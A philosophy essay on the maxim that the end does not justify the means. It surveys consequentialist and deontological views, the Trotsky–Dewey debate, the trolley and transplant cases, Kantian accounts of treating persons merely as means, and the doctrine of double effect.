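# Whether the end can justify the means: constraints on harming people for good purposes, and their limits in moral dilemmas

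## What "the end does not justify the means" can mean

People ordinarily use the maxim "the end does not justify the means" to criticize someone who lies, tortures or kills for the sake of something good. Moral philosophers mostly discuss a narrower principle, that a good end does not justify harming an innocent person as a means to it. Some defenders of the principle treat it as a foundation of ethics, a condition that every act must meet before anyone considers its benefits. Others think it has weight, perhaps a great deal, but that enough good can outweigh it.

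The dispute divides two families of moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even though they would have the best results. Deontologists typically believe in constraints, which are moral prohibitions on kinds of act that hold even in such cases. "Results" has a wide sense here. As Rawling explains in *Deontology*, a consequentialist may count acts themselves as making the world better or worse, so that a killing is bad over and above the death. Both sides can therefore agree that killing is bad, but they disagree about whether a person must sometimes refrain from it even though refraining leaves the world worse.

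The maxim has no single author. In Romans 3:8, the apostle Paul rejects as slander the claim that he teaches people to do evil so that good may come, and Christian moralists turned his remark into a rule. People often credit Niccolò Machiavelli with the opposite maxim, that the end does justify the means, but he never wrote it in those words. *The Prince* makes the milder claim that people judge a ruler's actions by how they turn out. Immanuel Kant gave the principle its most influential philosophical form in 1785, when he wrote that one must never treat humanity merely as a means. Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought some acts were forbidden whatever their results, coined the word "consequentialism" in 1958 as a hostile label for a view she found in English moral philosophers from Henry Sidgwick onward.

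### The literal reading

Taken literally, the maxim seems false. A means is something a person does to achieve an end, and if the end does not justify it, it is hard to see what could. For example, cutting open a stranger's abdomen is justified when it is done to remove a diseased appendix, but would be terrible without such a purpose.

G. E. Moore defended the strongest version of this thought in "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that to call an act a duty is to say that the world as a whole will be better if the agent performs it than if the agent does anything else. His reason was that a duty must have unique value in some way, and it cannot be the only good thing or the best thing in the world, since the same would then be true of every other duty. Whether the act makes the world better depends on its effects as well as its own worth.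 Moore concluded that "right" means "cause of a good result", and that the end always will justify the means. He allowed that people who deny this might be trying to convey something true in another sense.

This settles the question by definition, which is too easy. If Moore were correct, it would be self-contradictory to think that a certain killing would have the best results and still be wrong, yet people who think this seem to make perfect sense. Moore later gave up the definition. In *Results the Test of Right and Wrong*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he granted that "duty" and "expedient" differ in meaning, because otherwise it would be a tautology to say that we ought to do whatever has the best consequences. He relied instead on a claim he took to be self-evident, that knowingly making the world worse on the whole is always wrong, and admitted that he knew no other way to refute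 someone who clearly denied it.

In the 1912 chapter, Moore also distinguishes two beliefs that might lead a person to say that one should never do evil that good may come. The first is that evildoing never has the best results overall, and the second is that it would be wrong even if it did. Only the second belief amounts to a constraint. Moore suspected that most people who repeat the maxim hold the first belief and have never quite separated it from the second. He also thought the first belief unlikely to be true, because the results of an act depend on its circumstances, and these vary too much for every murder to turn out worse than its alternatives.

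### Trotsky and Dewey

The best-known dispute over the literal reading was between the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky and the American philosopher John Dewey, who both accepted that ends justify means. In April 1937 a commission under Dewey held hearings in Mexico on the Moscow Trials, and it later cleared Trotsky of the charges against him. Trotsky then wrote an essay on revolutionary morality, which *The New International* printed in June 1938, and Dewey criticised it in the same magazine that August. Novack (1965) records that Trotsky planned a reply but other work kept him from writing it.

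According to Macpherson's *Trotsky's Morals And Ours* (1979), Trotsky was answering former sympathisers who held that Bolsheviks and Stalinists alike had acted on the maxim that the end justifies any means, even the execution of hostages. Trotsky did not disown the maxim. "A means can be justified only by its end," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Workers Vanguard's *On Revolutionary Morality* (2006), but he added that the end must be justified too. He found that justification in the growth of human power over nature and the abolition of one person's power over another. His illustration, which Macpherson quotes, came from what he took to be the real teaching of the Jesuits, that shooting is morally neutral in itself but is a virtue when the target is a mad dog threatening a child and a crime when the aim is murder.

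Trotsky's *Their Morals and Ours* also covers harder applications. It argues that anyone who wanted Franco beaten in Spain had to accept civil war, which in modern times meant killing old people and children. Trotsky took full responsibility for his 1919 decree on hostages, which put at risk the relatives of commanders who betrayed the Red Army, and said the struggle against the oppressors had made it necessary. But he ruled out means that set one part of the working class against another or try to make the masses happy without their taking part. These exclusions all concern damage to the revolution, so they do not protect an innocent hostage whose death would help it.

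In *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, Di Basilio distinguishes two charges that Trotsky's accusers might have been making. The first is only that ends justify means, which is empty because the purpose of an end is to justify means. The second, that the Bolsheviks would use any means at all, has content, but Di Basilio thinks it hypocritical because bourgeois morality also excuses otherwise inadmissible means when they serve its own ends.

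In *On Their Morals and Ours* (1938), Dewey agreed that only consequences can justify any means, and he rejected every appeal to conscience or eternal truths. But he distinguished two senses of "end": the end-in-view, which is the result a person has in mind and hopes for, and the consequences that the means actually produce. He thought the maxim had earned its bad name because people let the end-in-view justify the means and then felt excused from finding out what the means would really do. In his view, Trotsky had made this mistake by deducing class struggle from a supposed law of history, as though a physician could deduce the only route to health from a law of biology without examining any more patients.

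Dewey set out his positive view in an earlier book, *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). "Not the end—in the singular—justifies the means," he wrote, because an act has many effects and all of them have to be counted, including the unwelcome ones. He compared someone who picks out the one effect they like and calls it the end to a person who holds a finger close to the eye and decides that it is bigger than the mountain behind it. A lie that saves a man's soul still has the usual effects of tampering with good faith, and people condemn lying because of those effects.

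Macpherson, following Novack, thought Trotsky won the exchange because Dewey failed to see how the aims of a class become built into a society through its history. That reply concerns Marxism and does not answer Dewey's point about means. Much of what people object to in revolutionaries, and in the statesmen and industrialists Dewey also had in mind, is this habit of counting one result and ignoring the rest.

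Dewey's test does not give the maxim's defenders everything they want. In the hostage case, it requires us to count the terror, the reprisals, and the habits that a government acquires by shooting people's relatives. If shooting the hostages would still have better results overall, the test permits it. In Moore's terms, Dewey gives reasons to expect that evil means will seldom have the best results, but no reason to refrain from them when they do.

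### Three usable readings

On the most modest reading, the maxim means that a good end does not justify every means. This is true, and nobody in the dispute needs to deny it. A consequentialist will reject a means that does more harm than the end does good, or one that is harsher than an equally effective alternative.

A far stronger claim is that no end can justify certain means. This is absolutism, the view that there is at least one constraint nobody may ever breach, whatever the results. McNaughton and Rawling, in a paper also called *Deontology*, give two examples, the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person and Kant's notorious view that it would be wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. In a case of Rawling's, you can calm an angry mob, and so save many innocent people, by killing one innocent person yourself. An absolutist about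 such killing refuses, however many people the mob will kill. A threshold deontologist also refuses in ordinary cases, but may permit the killing, or even require it, when thousands would otherwise die. Absolutism of this kind is not especially about means, since it forbids killing an innocent person out of spite just as firmly. The question of means comes up because people who kill for a good cause, unlike those who kill out of spite, have a justification to offer.

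On the remaining reading, the saying means that harming someone as a means needs more justification than causing the same harm in another way, without specifying how much more. Someone could accept this and still think that saving a hundred lives justifies killing one person. An absolutist who forbade every act that led to an innocent person's death, whether or not the death was a means, would not need this distinction.

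Like the comparative reading, the principle concerns harm that someone inflicts as a means, and it can vary in strength. It may hold absolutely, hold up to a threshold, or be only a pro tanto duty, which has real weight but can be outweighed by other duties. An argument for the principle at one strength need not support it at another, and much confusion comes from shifting from one strength to another.

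### Transplant, Trolley and Footbridge

Testing the comparative reading requires cases in which the same amount of harm comes about in different ways. The three standard cases derive from papers by Philippa Foot (1967) and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1976 and 1985).

- In Transplant, a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient. By killing the healthy one and distributing the organs, the surgeon can save the five.
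- In Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill five workers on the track unless someone switches it to a siding, where it will kill one.
- In Footbridge, nobody can divert the trolley, but someone can push a large man into its path. The collision will kill him and stop the trolley before it reaches the five.

In each case, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), which calls the third case Fat Man, reports that most people think switching the trolley is permissible, and some think it is a duty. It also reports that nearly everyone condemns the surgeon and most condemn the push.

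A consequentialist who looks only at the deaths has to treat the three cases alike. One who also counts further effects could treat Transplant differently, since patients might panic once they learned what surgeons do. But the description of Transplant rules out such effects, and many people still judge the killing wrong. They seem to object to the killing itself, not to the effects of its becoming known.

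The encyclopedia's explanation closely fits the comparative reading. In Transplant and Footbridge, the five can be saved only by using the victim's body. In Trolley, they would also be saved if the siding were empty. The one worker's death does not help save them, so the person at the switch does not use anyone.

This is evidence for the comparative reading, but the cases also differ in other ways, any of which might explain the verdicts. Switching a trolley redirects an existing danger, whereas the surgeon creates a new one, and pushing a man is more violent than moving a lever. The verdicts also don't support absolutism. They show that saving five does not justify killing one as a means, but leave open whether saving five thousand would.

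### What "foundational" can mean

People who call the principle a foundation of ethics may have any of three ideas in mind.

In one sense, the principle is foundational if one must check it before counting benefits. A surgeon would then rule out killing the healthy patient without comparing five lives with one. Deontologists often express this by saying that the right is prior to the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, an agent may not break a moral norm no matter how much good that would do, even when the good consists in other people keeping the same norm. A threshold deontologist can accept only a qualified version of this view, because one has to look at the benefits to know whether they have reached the threshold.

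In another sense, the principle is foundational if its authority does not derive from anything deeper. Rule consequentialism, by contrast, includes a rule against killing the innocent because the world goes better when people generally accept it. McNaughton and Rawling take it to be a mark of deontology that some such considerations count in their own right. They also distinguish a weaker and a stronger sense of "basic". A duty is basic in the weaker sense if no broader duty covers it, as with the duty to keep promises. The duty to repay a loan is basic in neither sense, because borrowers promise to return the money, and the duty to keep promises covers this. Kant and the contemporary philosopher T. M. Scanlon hold that even a duty that is basic in the weaker sense must pass a further test that is in some way definitive of morality. The British philosopher W. D. Ross denied that any such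 test exists and held that we can see the truth of the basic duties directly.

In the last sense, sufficiency, the principle is foundational if it is enough to settle every case. Suppose a rescuer with one rope can throw it to one drowning stranger or to two others. Either way, the rescuer harms nobody as a means, so the principle does not settle whom to save. Adding more duties fills such gaps but creates conflicts. For instance, someone may be able to keep a promise only by harming another person. Ross thought that one has to weigh such conflicting duties by discernment and judgement, without a higher rule.

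Actual theories can accept some of the three claims without the others. Ross's duty not to harm others is not derived from any other principle, but it is weighed against other duties. A rule consequentialist might train people to check the rule against killing before they think about benefits, while deriving the rule itself from benefits. An absolutist can insist on checking the principle first and find that it permits several acts without settling which to choose. The simplest form of consequentialism comes nearest to meeting the last two conditions, because its one principle, to do the most good, rests on no further test and gives a verdict in every case except ties. An argument that the principle about means is foundational in one of these ways therefore does not show that it is foundational in the other two.

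## When a person is treated merely as a means

Philosophers who want the principle to be a foundation of ethics often start from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant believed that morality has one supreme law, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several versions. One of these, the Formula of Humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By "humanity" he meant the capacity to act on principles and to set ends of one's own. The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time without doing anything wrong. In an example from Samuel Kerstein's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Treating Persons as Means*, customers use waiters to get dinner and waiters use customers to get tips.

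Kant's example was a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant wrote that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot "contain the end" of the action in himself. Much of the later debate is about what Kant meant by this.

Kant's prohibition differs from the principle about harm in two ways. It covers uses of people that do no harm, such as a lie that leaves its victim no worse off, and he took it to be absolute. He did not think it settled every case. Someone who refuses to help a drowning stranger uses nobody, but still acts wrongly in his view.

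### Using a person at all

Before asking when someone uses a person *merely* as a means, we need to know what it is to use a person at all. A simple answer is that you use someone whenever you intentionally do something to them to achieve one of your ends. Kerstein tests this with the case of an usher at a concert who sees a small child slipping through a balcony railing and pushes a spectator aside to reach the child. The usher intentionally does something to the spectator to achieve an end, but it seems odd to say that she uses him, because he is just in her way.

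Kerstein therefore adds the condition that the agent must also intend the other's presence or participation to contribute to the end. A bus passenger meets this condition because the passenger needs the driver to drive, but the usher does not, because an empty aisle would have suited her better. The condition also fits Trolley and Footbridge, since only the person who pushes the large man uses anyone.

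This definition makes "using" narrower than "harming as a means". Suppose the usher could clear her path only by knocking the spectator unconscious. She would harm him as a means of reaching the child, but she would still not be using him. So anyone who thinks the principle holds because it is wrong to use people must either leave this harm out of the principle or find another reason to include it.

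Kerstein's condition also implies that a doctor who treats a patient uses that patient, which some philosophers find implausible. *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* (Kleingeld 2020) gives a definition that avoids this implication. On Kleingeld's reading of Kant, you use someone only if, in your own reasoning, that person serves to bring about your end. Her example is a woman at a dark music festival who sits on a man in a drunken coma, thinking he is a large bag. An onlooker might say she is using the man as a seat, but in her own reasoning she is using a bag. A bystander who resuscitates a collapsed jogger to save her life is not using the jogger either, because the resuscitation is the means and the jogger's life is the end. Kleingeld blames some of the confusion on English translators who wrote "treat" where Kant's German has "use".

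### Tests based on sharing the end

Kant's remark that the lender cannot "contain the end" suggests that you use someone merely as a means if they cannot share the end for which you are using them. The relevant end is the borrower's immediate one, to get the money and keep it. His ultimate end might be to cure cancer, which the lender could easily share. It is unclear what "cannot" means here, and Kerstein discusses three possibilities.

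"Cannot" might mean that sharing the end is logically impossible. This seems to fit the false promise, because a lender who wanted the borrower to keep the money would be making a gift, not a loan. But it has trouble with an ordinary mugging. Suppose a man with a gun demands $100 from a passerby. By coincidence, the passerby might have been planning to give this very man $100 and failed to recognise him. This is far-fetched but not contradictory, so it is logically possible for the victim to share the mugger's end. The definition would then imply that the mugger does not treat the victim merely as a means, which makes it of little use.

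Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, takes "cannot" to mean that the other person lacks the opportunity to share your end, as happens if your behaviour prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to it. This covers both earlier cases, because the borrower hides the choice from the lender and the mugger takes it away from the passerby. In Kerstein's counterexample, a group of young men lost on a mountain without water spot a hiker who knows the way down and follow him. Embarrassed to need his help, they make sure he never notices them. He has no chance to choose whether to guide them, but it is hard to believe that they wrong him.

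To repair the test, Lina Papadaki proposed counting the agent's behaviour only if the other person has a right to make the choice. If the hiker has no such right against people who walk behind him, the young men haven't treated him merely as a means. But now we can't apply the test until we know what rights people have.

The remaining possibility is that sharing the end would be irrational. Kant held that anyone who wills an end must either will the necessary means within their power or give up the end. You cannot rationally plan to buy a house while planning to give away the down payment. Similarly, the healthy patient in Transplant cannot rationally plan to attend his daughter's wedding while pursuing the surgeon's aim of removing his heart and lungs. If he would not give up the wedding even after learning whom his organs would save, he cannot share the surgeon's end.

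This version doesn't depend on an account of rights, and it gives the expected answer about the surgeon, but it has trouble with competitions. Kerstein's *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009) uses the example of a tennis tournament. You need an opponent to win, and your opponent, who also wants to win, cannot rationally share your aim of taking first place. The test therefore implies that you wrong her by trying to beat her, even if you play fairly. The natural reply is that she agreed to play, but that relies on consent, which the test was supposed to do without.

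### Whether the other could consent

Onora O'Neill observes in *Between consenting adults* that people readily condemn using others but agree very little about what it involves. On her account, as Kerstein presents it, you use someone merely as a means if they cannot consent to the use, and they can consent only if they could stop it by refusing. A repairman who lies about what is wrong with your refrigerator fails this test, because you can't refuse a deception you don't know about. The mugger fails it too, because he will take the money whatever you say.

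O'Neill writes that a person must be able to "avert or modify" the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* points out a problem with "modify". A victim who persuades a mugger to take only half the money has modified the robbery, but was never free to refuse it.

The standard counterexample to O'Neill's test is a passerby who resuscitates a collapsed jogger. The jogger is unconscious and can't refuse, so by this test the passerby seems to use her merely as a means. One could reply that the test should apply only when the agent has *made* the other person unable to consent. But then a man who sexually assaults someone drugged by a stranger would pass the test, provided he had no part in the drugging. You would fail it if you lied to your sister-in-law to keep your wife's birthday party secret.

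Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, gives a more serious case of innocent deception. You ask me whether Grey committed a murder. He did, but if I tell you, you won't be able to hide that you know, and he will kill you too. So I lie. You can't consent to this lie at the time, because it works only if you don't know I'm lying. But Parfit regards that as a technical problem. If you could erase your own memories, you could agree to the lie and then forget the conversation.

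Parfit also noticed that a test based on the chance to refuse can fail when an act affects several people. Suppose a building is collapsing and rescuers can save either your leg or the life of a stranger, Black. If you and Black can each veto the rescuers' choice, they may have no permissible option. Parfit therefore suggested that Kant meant *rational* consent, so that it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally agree to if they knew the facts. You could rationally agree to lose your leg so that Black can live, but Black could not rationally agree to die so that you can keep your leg.

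This test gives a sensible answer in the collapsing building but a surprising one in Footbridge. Parfit thinks the person on the bridge could rationally give up her life to save five others. If so, she could also rationally consent to being killed to save them, and the test permits killing her even if she would refuse. Kerstein adds that the same reasoning could permit killing the patient in Transplant, even as he begs for his life. Parfit accepts the result about Footbridge. He says the killing may well be wrong, but that the requirement of rational consent does not explain why. Kleingeld replies that Kant never held this requirement, since he nowhere permits killing or theft on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed.

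### Whether the other does consent

The simplest test is whether the person in fact agrees. This rules out the mugging, Transplant and Footbridge, but Kleingeld shows that it is not quite right. She imagines a genocidal dictator who forces members of a persecuted group into dangerous medical experiments. One victim, a utilitarian, sincerely consents because he believes the results will benefit humanity. The dictator would have used him even without his consent. It would be strange to say that she uses every victim except him merely as a means.

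Kleingeld solves this by placing the condition in the agent's reasoning. On her account, you use someone merely as a means if and only if you use them for your ends without making the use depend, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent to it. The dictator still uses people merely as means if she starts choosing only volunteers because it amuses her. As evidence that Kant meant actual consent, Kleingeld cites Kant's lectures on natural law, where he says of a servant under contract that he "must also will it".

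*Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld 2024), a reply to critics, discusses mistakes about consent. Suppose a careful researcher believes that all her subjects have consented, but one subject's identical twin signed the form as a trick. She did not use that subject merely as a means, because she did everything the condition requires of an agent. But a man who has sex with a visibly uncomfortable woman, and persuades himself that she consents, does use her merely as a means, because he is to blame for his false belief.

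Kerstein objects that a physician might be able to save an unconscious patient only by using him, without his consent, in a study of an experimental treatment. Kleingeld replies that presuming consent is defensible when a treatment offers the only chance of survival, unless there is evidence that the patient would refuse. This is reasonable, but it means that the test no longer always requires actual consent.

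Kerstein takes from G. A. Cohen a trivial case that is harder for Kleingeld. Someone moves so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses him without asking, so by Kleingeld's condition she uses him merely as a means. The hikers who secretly follow a stranger seem to fail the condition too. A defender of the principle about harm can ignore both cases, because nobody in them is harmed. That principle also protects only innocent people, so it allows the victim of two muggers to escape by shoving one into the other, even though he uses that mugger without consent and perhaps hurts him. Adding a consent condition to the principle therefore works better than making consent the whole test.

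Kahn objects in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* that no consent test can be what Kant meant. Kant thought that people can use *themselves* merely as means, as in servility, and that unmarried couples who have sex use each other merely as means, even if both are willing. Kahn also disputes the translation. The German verb in the false-promise passage is *einstimmen*, which he would translate as "align" or "attune". He lists twenty passages where Kant uses the word or its relatives, and in most of them "consent" makes little or no sense. Kleingeld partly answers the point about servility by holding that it is wrong to consent to some things, and wrong to ask others to consent to them. But then a willing victim's agreement is sometimes not enough, for reasons that do not come from consent itself.

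### Whether "merely as a means" describes an attitude

Parfit had a more basic objection to all these tests. He took "merely" at face value and held that you treat someone merely as a means if you regard them as a tool and would do to them whatever best served your aims. He compared two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses the most effective methods, however much pain they cause, while the other uses only painless methods, though she knows they work less well. Both use the animals, but only the first uses them merely as means. This would still be true if the most effective experiment happened to be painless and both scientists did the same thing.

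If treating someone merely as a means is a matter of attitude, we cannot use it to tell which acts are wrong. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine, and would rob her if it were worth the trouble. He treats her merely as a means, but does nothing wrong by paying for his coffee. Parfit considers limiting the prohibition to acts that harm people without their consent, but this would still rule out some permissible acts. Suppose the gangster can save his child's life only by bruising a stranger's leg. Even though he cares nothing for the stranger, he may bruise her leg, as anyone else may in his position.

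A person can also be harmed, and perhaps wronged, without being treated merely as a means. Bandits once stopped a boat on which Parfit's mother was travelling in China. Their moral code let them take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings to keep. They may have acted wrongly, but in Parfit's view they did not treat her merely as a means. He uses this kind of case against Robert Nozick, who thought that sacrificing people without their consent violates the Kantian idea that they are not merely means. Suppose a malfunctioning machine is about to kill you. Destroying one of Blue's fingers would save your life but leave you paralysed, while destroying two would also prevent the paralysis. You destroy one finger and accept the paralysis. Whether or not this is permissible, you do not seem to regard Blue as a mere tool.

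Scanlon reached a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) from the more general claim that an agent's intentions do not usually affect whether an act is permissible, although they do affect what it reveals about the agent. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) draws the same parallel, using the example of an egoist who saves someone's life only for the reward. His act has no moral worth, but it was not wrong. Kerstein describes a harder case, in which a salesman threatens to tell the office that his manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. She thinks he is joking, everyone already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads, so she hands them over. Some philosophers think he still wronged her. Kerstein cites Scanlon for the alternative view that the salesman only revealed a bad attitude.

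Kantians reply by separating the outward act from the policy behind it. Kleingeld imagines a would-be hero who roams parks looking for collapsed joggers to resuscitate, purely to become famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means, and his policy is wrong, but resuscitating her is still permissible. Kant said much the same about a shopkeeper who charges children the fair price only because it is good for business. The gangster's coffee fits this pattern. In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld adds that some acts are wrong whatever the agent's policy, because nobody can perform them without using someone merely as a means. Her example is taking organs from an unsuspecting healthy person to save several patients.

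This answers the gangster case, but it gives up the idea that the agent's attitude explains the wrong. A surgeon who kills the healthy patient does the same wrong whether he weeps over the patient or sees only spare parts, because the patient did not agree. Kleingeld's example also depends on the lack of consent, which the word "unsuspecting" implies. So she and Parfit can agree that a cold attitude doesn't make the killing wrong. They partly mean different things by "merely as a means". By Kleingeld's definition, the bandits did use Parfit's mother merely as a means, since the limit they observed was their own rule and not her consent.

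Parfit and Kleingeld disagree mainly about how strong the constraint is. Parfit proposes that harming people without their consent is wrong unless it is the only way to achieve a good aim and the harm is not out of proportion to that aim. He thinks most people would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could stop a nuclear explosion that would kill a million. Kleingeld reads Kant's prohibition as absolute, so that we may not even trick an egoist into helping a good cause, though she leaves defending the prohibition for elsewhere. Parfit's proposal is easier to accept in the nuclear case, but it does not mention means, so it cannot by itself explain why most people judge Footbridge more harshly than Trolley.

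### What the tests take for granted

If the principle is to be foundational, resting on nothing deeper, its defender must define "merely as a means" without already knowing which acts wrong people. Several of the definitions don't meet this requirement. Papadaki's revision to handle the hikers case depends on the stranger's rights. Melissa Seymour Fahmy, whose definition Kerstein also discusses, says explicitly that you use someone merely as a means when your use of them violates a duty you owe them. On such a view, "the surgeon treated the patient merely as a means" does not explain why the surgeon wronged the patient, because we had to know that the patient was wronged before we could say it.

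Tests of actual consent also rely on moral judgements, although they look more independent of them. Kleingeld says that a thief who takes a woman's bag uses her merely as a means, which presupposes that the bag is hers. Kleingeld also argues that people who work in sweatshops or buy water at extortionate prices in an emergency do not genuinely consent, because they have no real alternative. But she presumes that the unconscious patient would consent, which shows that having only one way to survive doesn't always make consent worthless. To distinguish the sweatshop workers' case from the patient's, we need a view about which offers are exploitative and what people owe each other.

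Kahn would avoid the problem by leaving "merely as a means" undefined. He thinks the prohibition is absolute, but that we have to judge directly whether an act uses someone merely as a means, given the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture. The prohibition then doesn't depend on a theory of consent. But two people who disagree about Footbridge can both accept the prohibition and have no further test to settle their disagreement.

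The principle can still be foundational in the sense of coming first. A surgeon can ask whether the patient agreed before she counts the lives she might save. But she is then checking whether she would violate the patient's authority over his own body, and a defender of the principle still has to explain why the patient has that authority and how much good, if any, could override it.

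## Intended harm, foreseen harm and harm allowed

Nobody could obey a rule against doing anything that harms an innocent person. An essay in Public Discourse defending moral absolutes on natural-law grounds points out that such a rule would forbid a patient to refuse even the most burdensome treatment if refusing would shorten his life. A rule against *intentionally* harming people is easier to keep, because a person can always comply by refraining from acting. So anyone who wants the rule to be absolute has a strong reason to limit it to intended harm, and then needs a way to distinguish intended harm from other harm.

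### Double effect

The traditional tool for this is the doctrine of double effect. It holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a foreseen side effect, harm that it would be wrong to intend as an end or as a means. Historians usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that you may kill an attacker if you aim only to save your own life and use no more force than that requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a 1949 formulation by Joseph Mangan, which sets four conditions:

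1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that agents must also try to reduce the harm, even if this means taking more risk themselves.

The standard illustration compares two pilots. A terror bomber attacks a city to kill civilians and so frighten the enemy government into surrendering. A tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby. Suppose both raids would kill the same number of civilians and contribute equally to ending the war. Dropping a bomb is not wrong in itself, and ending the war might be a grave enough reason for either raid. But the terror bomber intends the deaths,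 because they are his means of forcing a surrender. The tactical bomber's raid would work just as well if nobody lived near the factory. He therefore meets the conditions about intention and means, but his raid may still be wrong if its benefits do not justify the deaths or if he could have spared some of the victims.

Modern wars almost always kill civilians. As McMahan (1994) observes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, people who want to condemn terrorism without becoming pacifists usually rely on the difference between intending those deaths and foreseeing them.

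The doctrine does not excuse every harm that a person merely foresees. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. Nobody's death was part of their plan, but they were still murderers, because earning a living is not a grave enough reason to kill. Deng (2025), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Just War, Legitimate Killing, and Double Effect*, describes Anscombe's objection to a similar misuse of the doctrine, the claim that the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki were incidental because President Truman's purpose was to end the war. Truman could have had that purpose and still used the killing as his means.

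Foot also suggests a way to tell intended harm from foreseen harm, which is to ask what the agent would do if the victim survived. In her version of Trolley, the driver of a runaway tram steers towards one man to avoid five. If the man survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver has no need to climb down and kill him. By contrast, a judge who frames an innocent man to satisfy rioters, who would otherwise kill five hostages, needs the man to die. If hanging fails, the judge has to find another way to kill him. Foot warns that this contrast does not yet show that intention matters in itself. The driver's victim has some chance of escaping, unlike the judge's, and even someone who cared only about results would take that into account.

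### The closeness problem

The judge needs his victim to die, but most people who harm others for a good cause do not. The surgeon in Transplant would still have the organs if the patient somehow survived without his heart and lungs. The person who pushes the large man off the footbridge needs something heavy on the track, and would be glad if the man stopped the trolley and was unhurt. Both could claim that they intended only to use a body and merely foresaw the death.

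Foot made fun of this defence with a story about cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, with the others trapped behind him and floodwater rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagined them arguing that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this argument, because the explosion and the death are too close together to count separately, but that they would have trouble saying how close is too close.

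Jonathan Bennett showed that even the terror bomber can use this defence. The bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the government surrenders. His plan would succeed even if they were all safe in deep shelters, as long as the government did not know it. The defence relies on what McMahan calls the narrow conception of an intended means, on which people intend only what they believe to be strictly necessary for their ends. Double effect would then forbid very little, because a victim's actual death is rarely necessary.

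The obvious reply is to count any harm close enough to what the agent intends as intended too. But many defenders of double effect rely on fine distinctions in other cases. In an example of McMahan's, your only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas think you can fire it intending only to incapacitate him. If his death can be separated from his being incapacitated by a flame-thrower, it is hard to see why a civilian's death cannot be separated from looking dead after an air raid.

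Catholic teaching on abortion faces the same problem. It has traditionally permitted surgeons to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although the fetus dies, but not to crush a fetus's skull to save a woman in labour. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the death is not strictly a means in the second operation either, since the mother would be saved even if the child somehow survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has clearly solved the problem of separating such cases.

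A further difficulty comes from a variant of the cave story that Anscombe discussed, in which the trapped party can either blow up the potholer or move a rock, which will open another way out but crush his head. According to Deng, Anscombe denied that double effect could establish that they may move the rock, because the death would follow so immediately that they could not regard it as a mere risk. The doctrine might seem to permit moving the rock and forbid the dynamite, since his death helps nobody if they move the rock. If Anscombe was right, though, closeness can matter even when the harm is of no use to the agent.

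### Quinn's repair

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, the American philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent intends to affect or involve the victim in some way that in fact leads to harm, rather than whether the agent intends the harm itself. He calls agency direct when someone deliberately involves a person in something because their involvement will serve a purpose, and the person is harmed as a result. Agency is indirect if the agent intends nothing of this kind for the victim, or if what the agent intends does not contribute to the harm.

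Quinn's version classifies the standard cases as most people expect. The terror bomber may want the civilians only to look dead, but he intends his bombs to hit them. The surgeon intends to cut the patient open, and the person on the footbridge intends the trolley to hit the large man. The tactical bomber doesn't intend anything to happen to the factory's neighbours. Quinn claimed only that direct harm needs a stronger justification than equal indirect harm, so his version supports the comparative reading of the maxim, not absolutism.

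Quinn also distinguished between exploiting a victim and removing an obstacle. The terror bomber exploits the civilians, since his plan would be useless against an empty city. The trapped potholers would be removing an obstacle, since they would be better off if the fat man had stayed at home. Quinn thought that exploiting people is harder to justify because it involves an offensive presumption that they are available for one's own purposes. The usher who knocks a spectator unconscious to reach a child harms the spectator as a means but, by Kerstein's definition, does not use him. On Quinn's view, there is still a special objection to what she does, though a weaker one than if she had exploited him.

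McMahan thinks Quinn's account is the best available but needs changing. Suppose it starts to rain and you ask your wealthy uncle to run out and roll up your car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, and it does. He died because you deliberately involved him in something that served your purpose, but you did nothing objectionable. Summoning someone to jury duty is also unobjectionable, though it restricts their liberty. Quinn dealt with such cases by applying his stricter standard only to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended.

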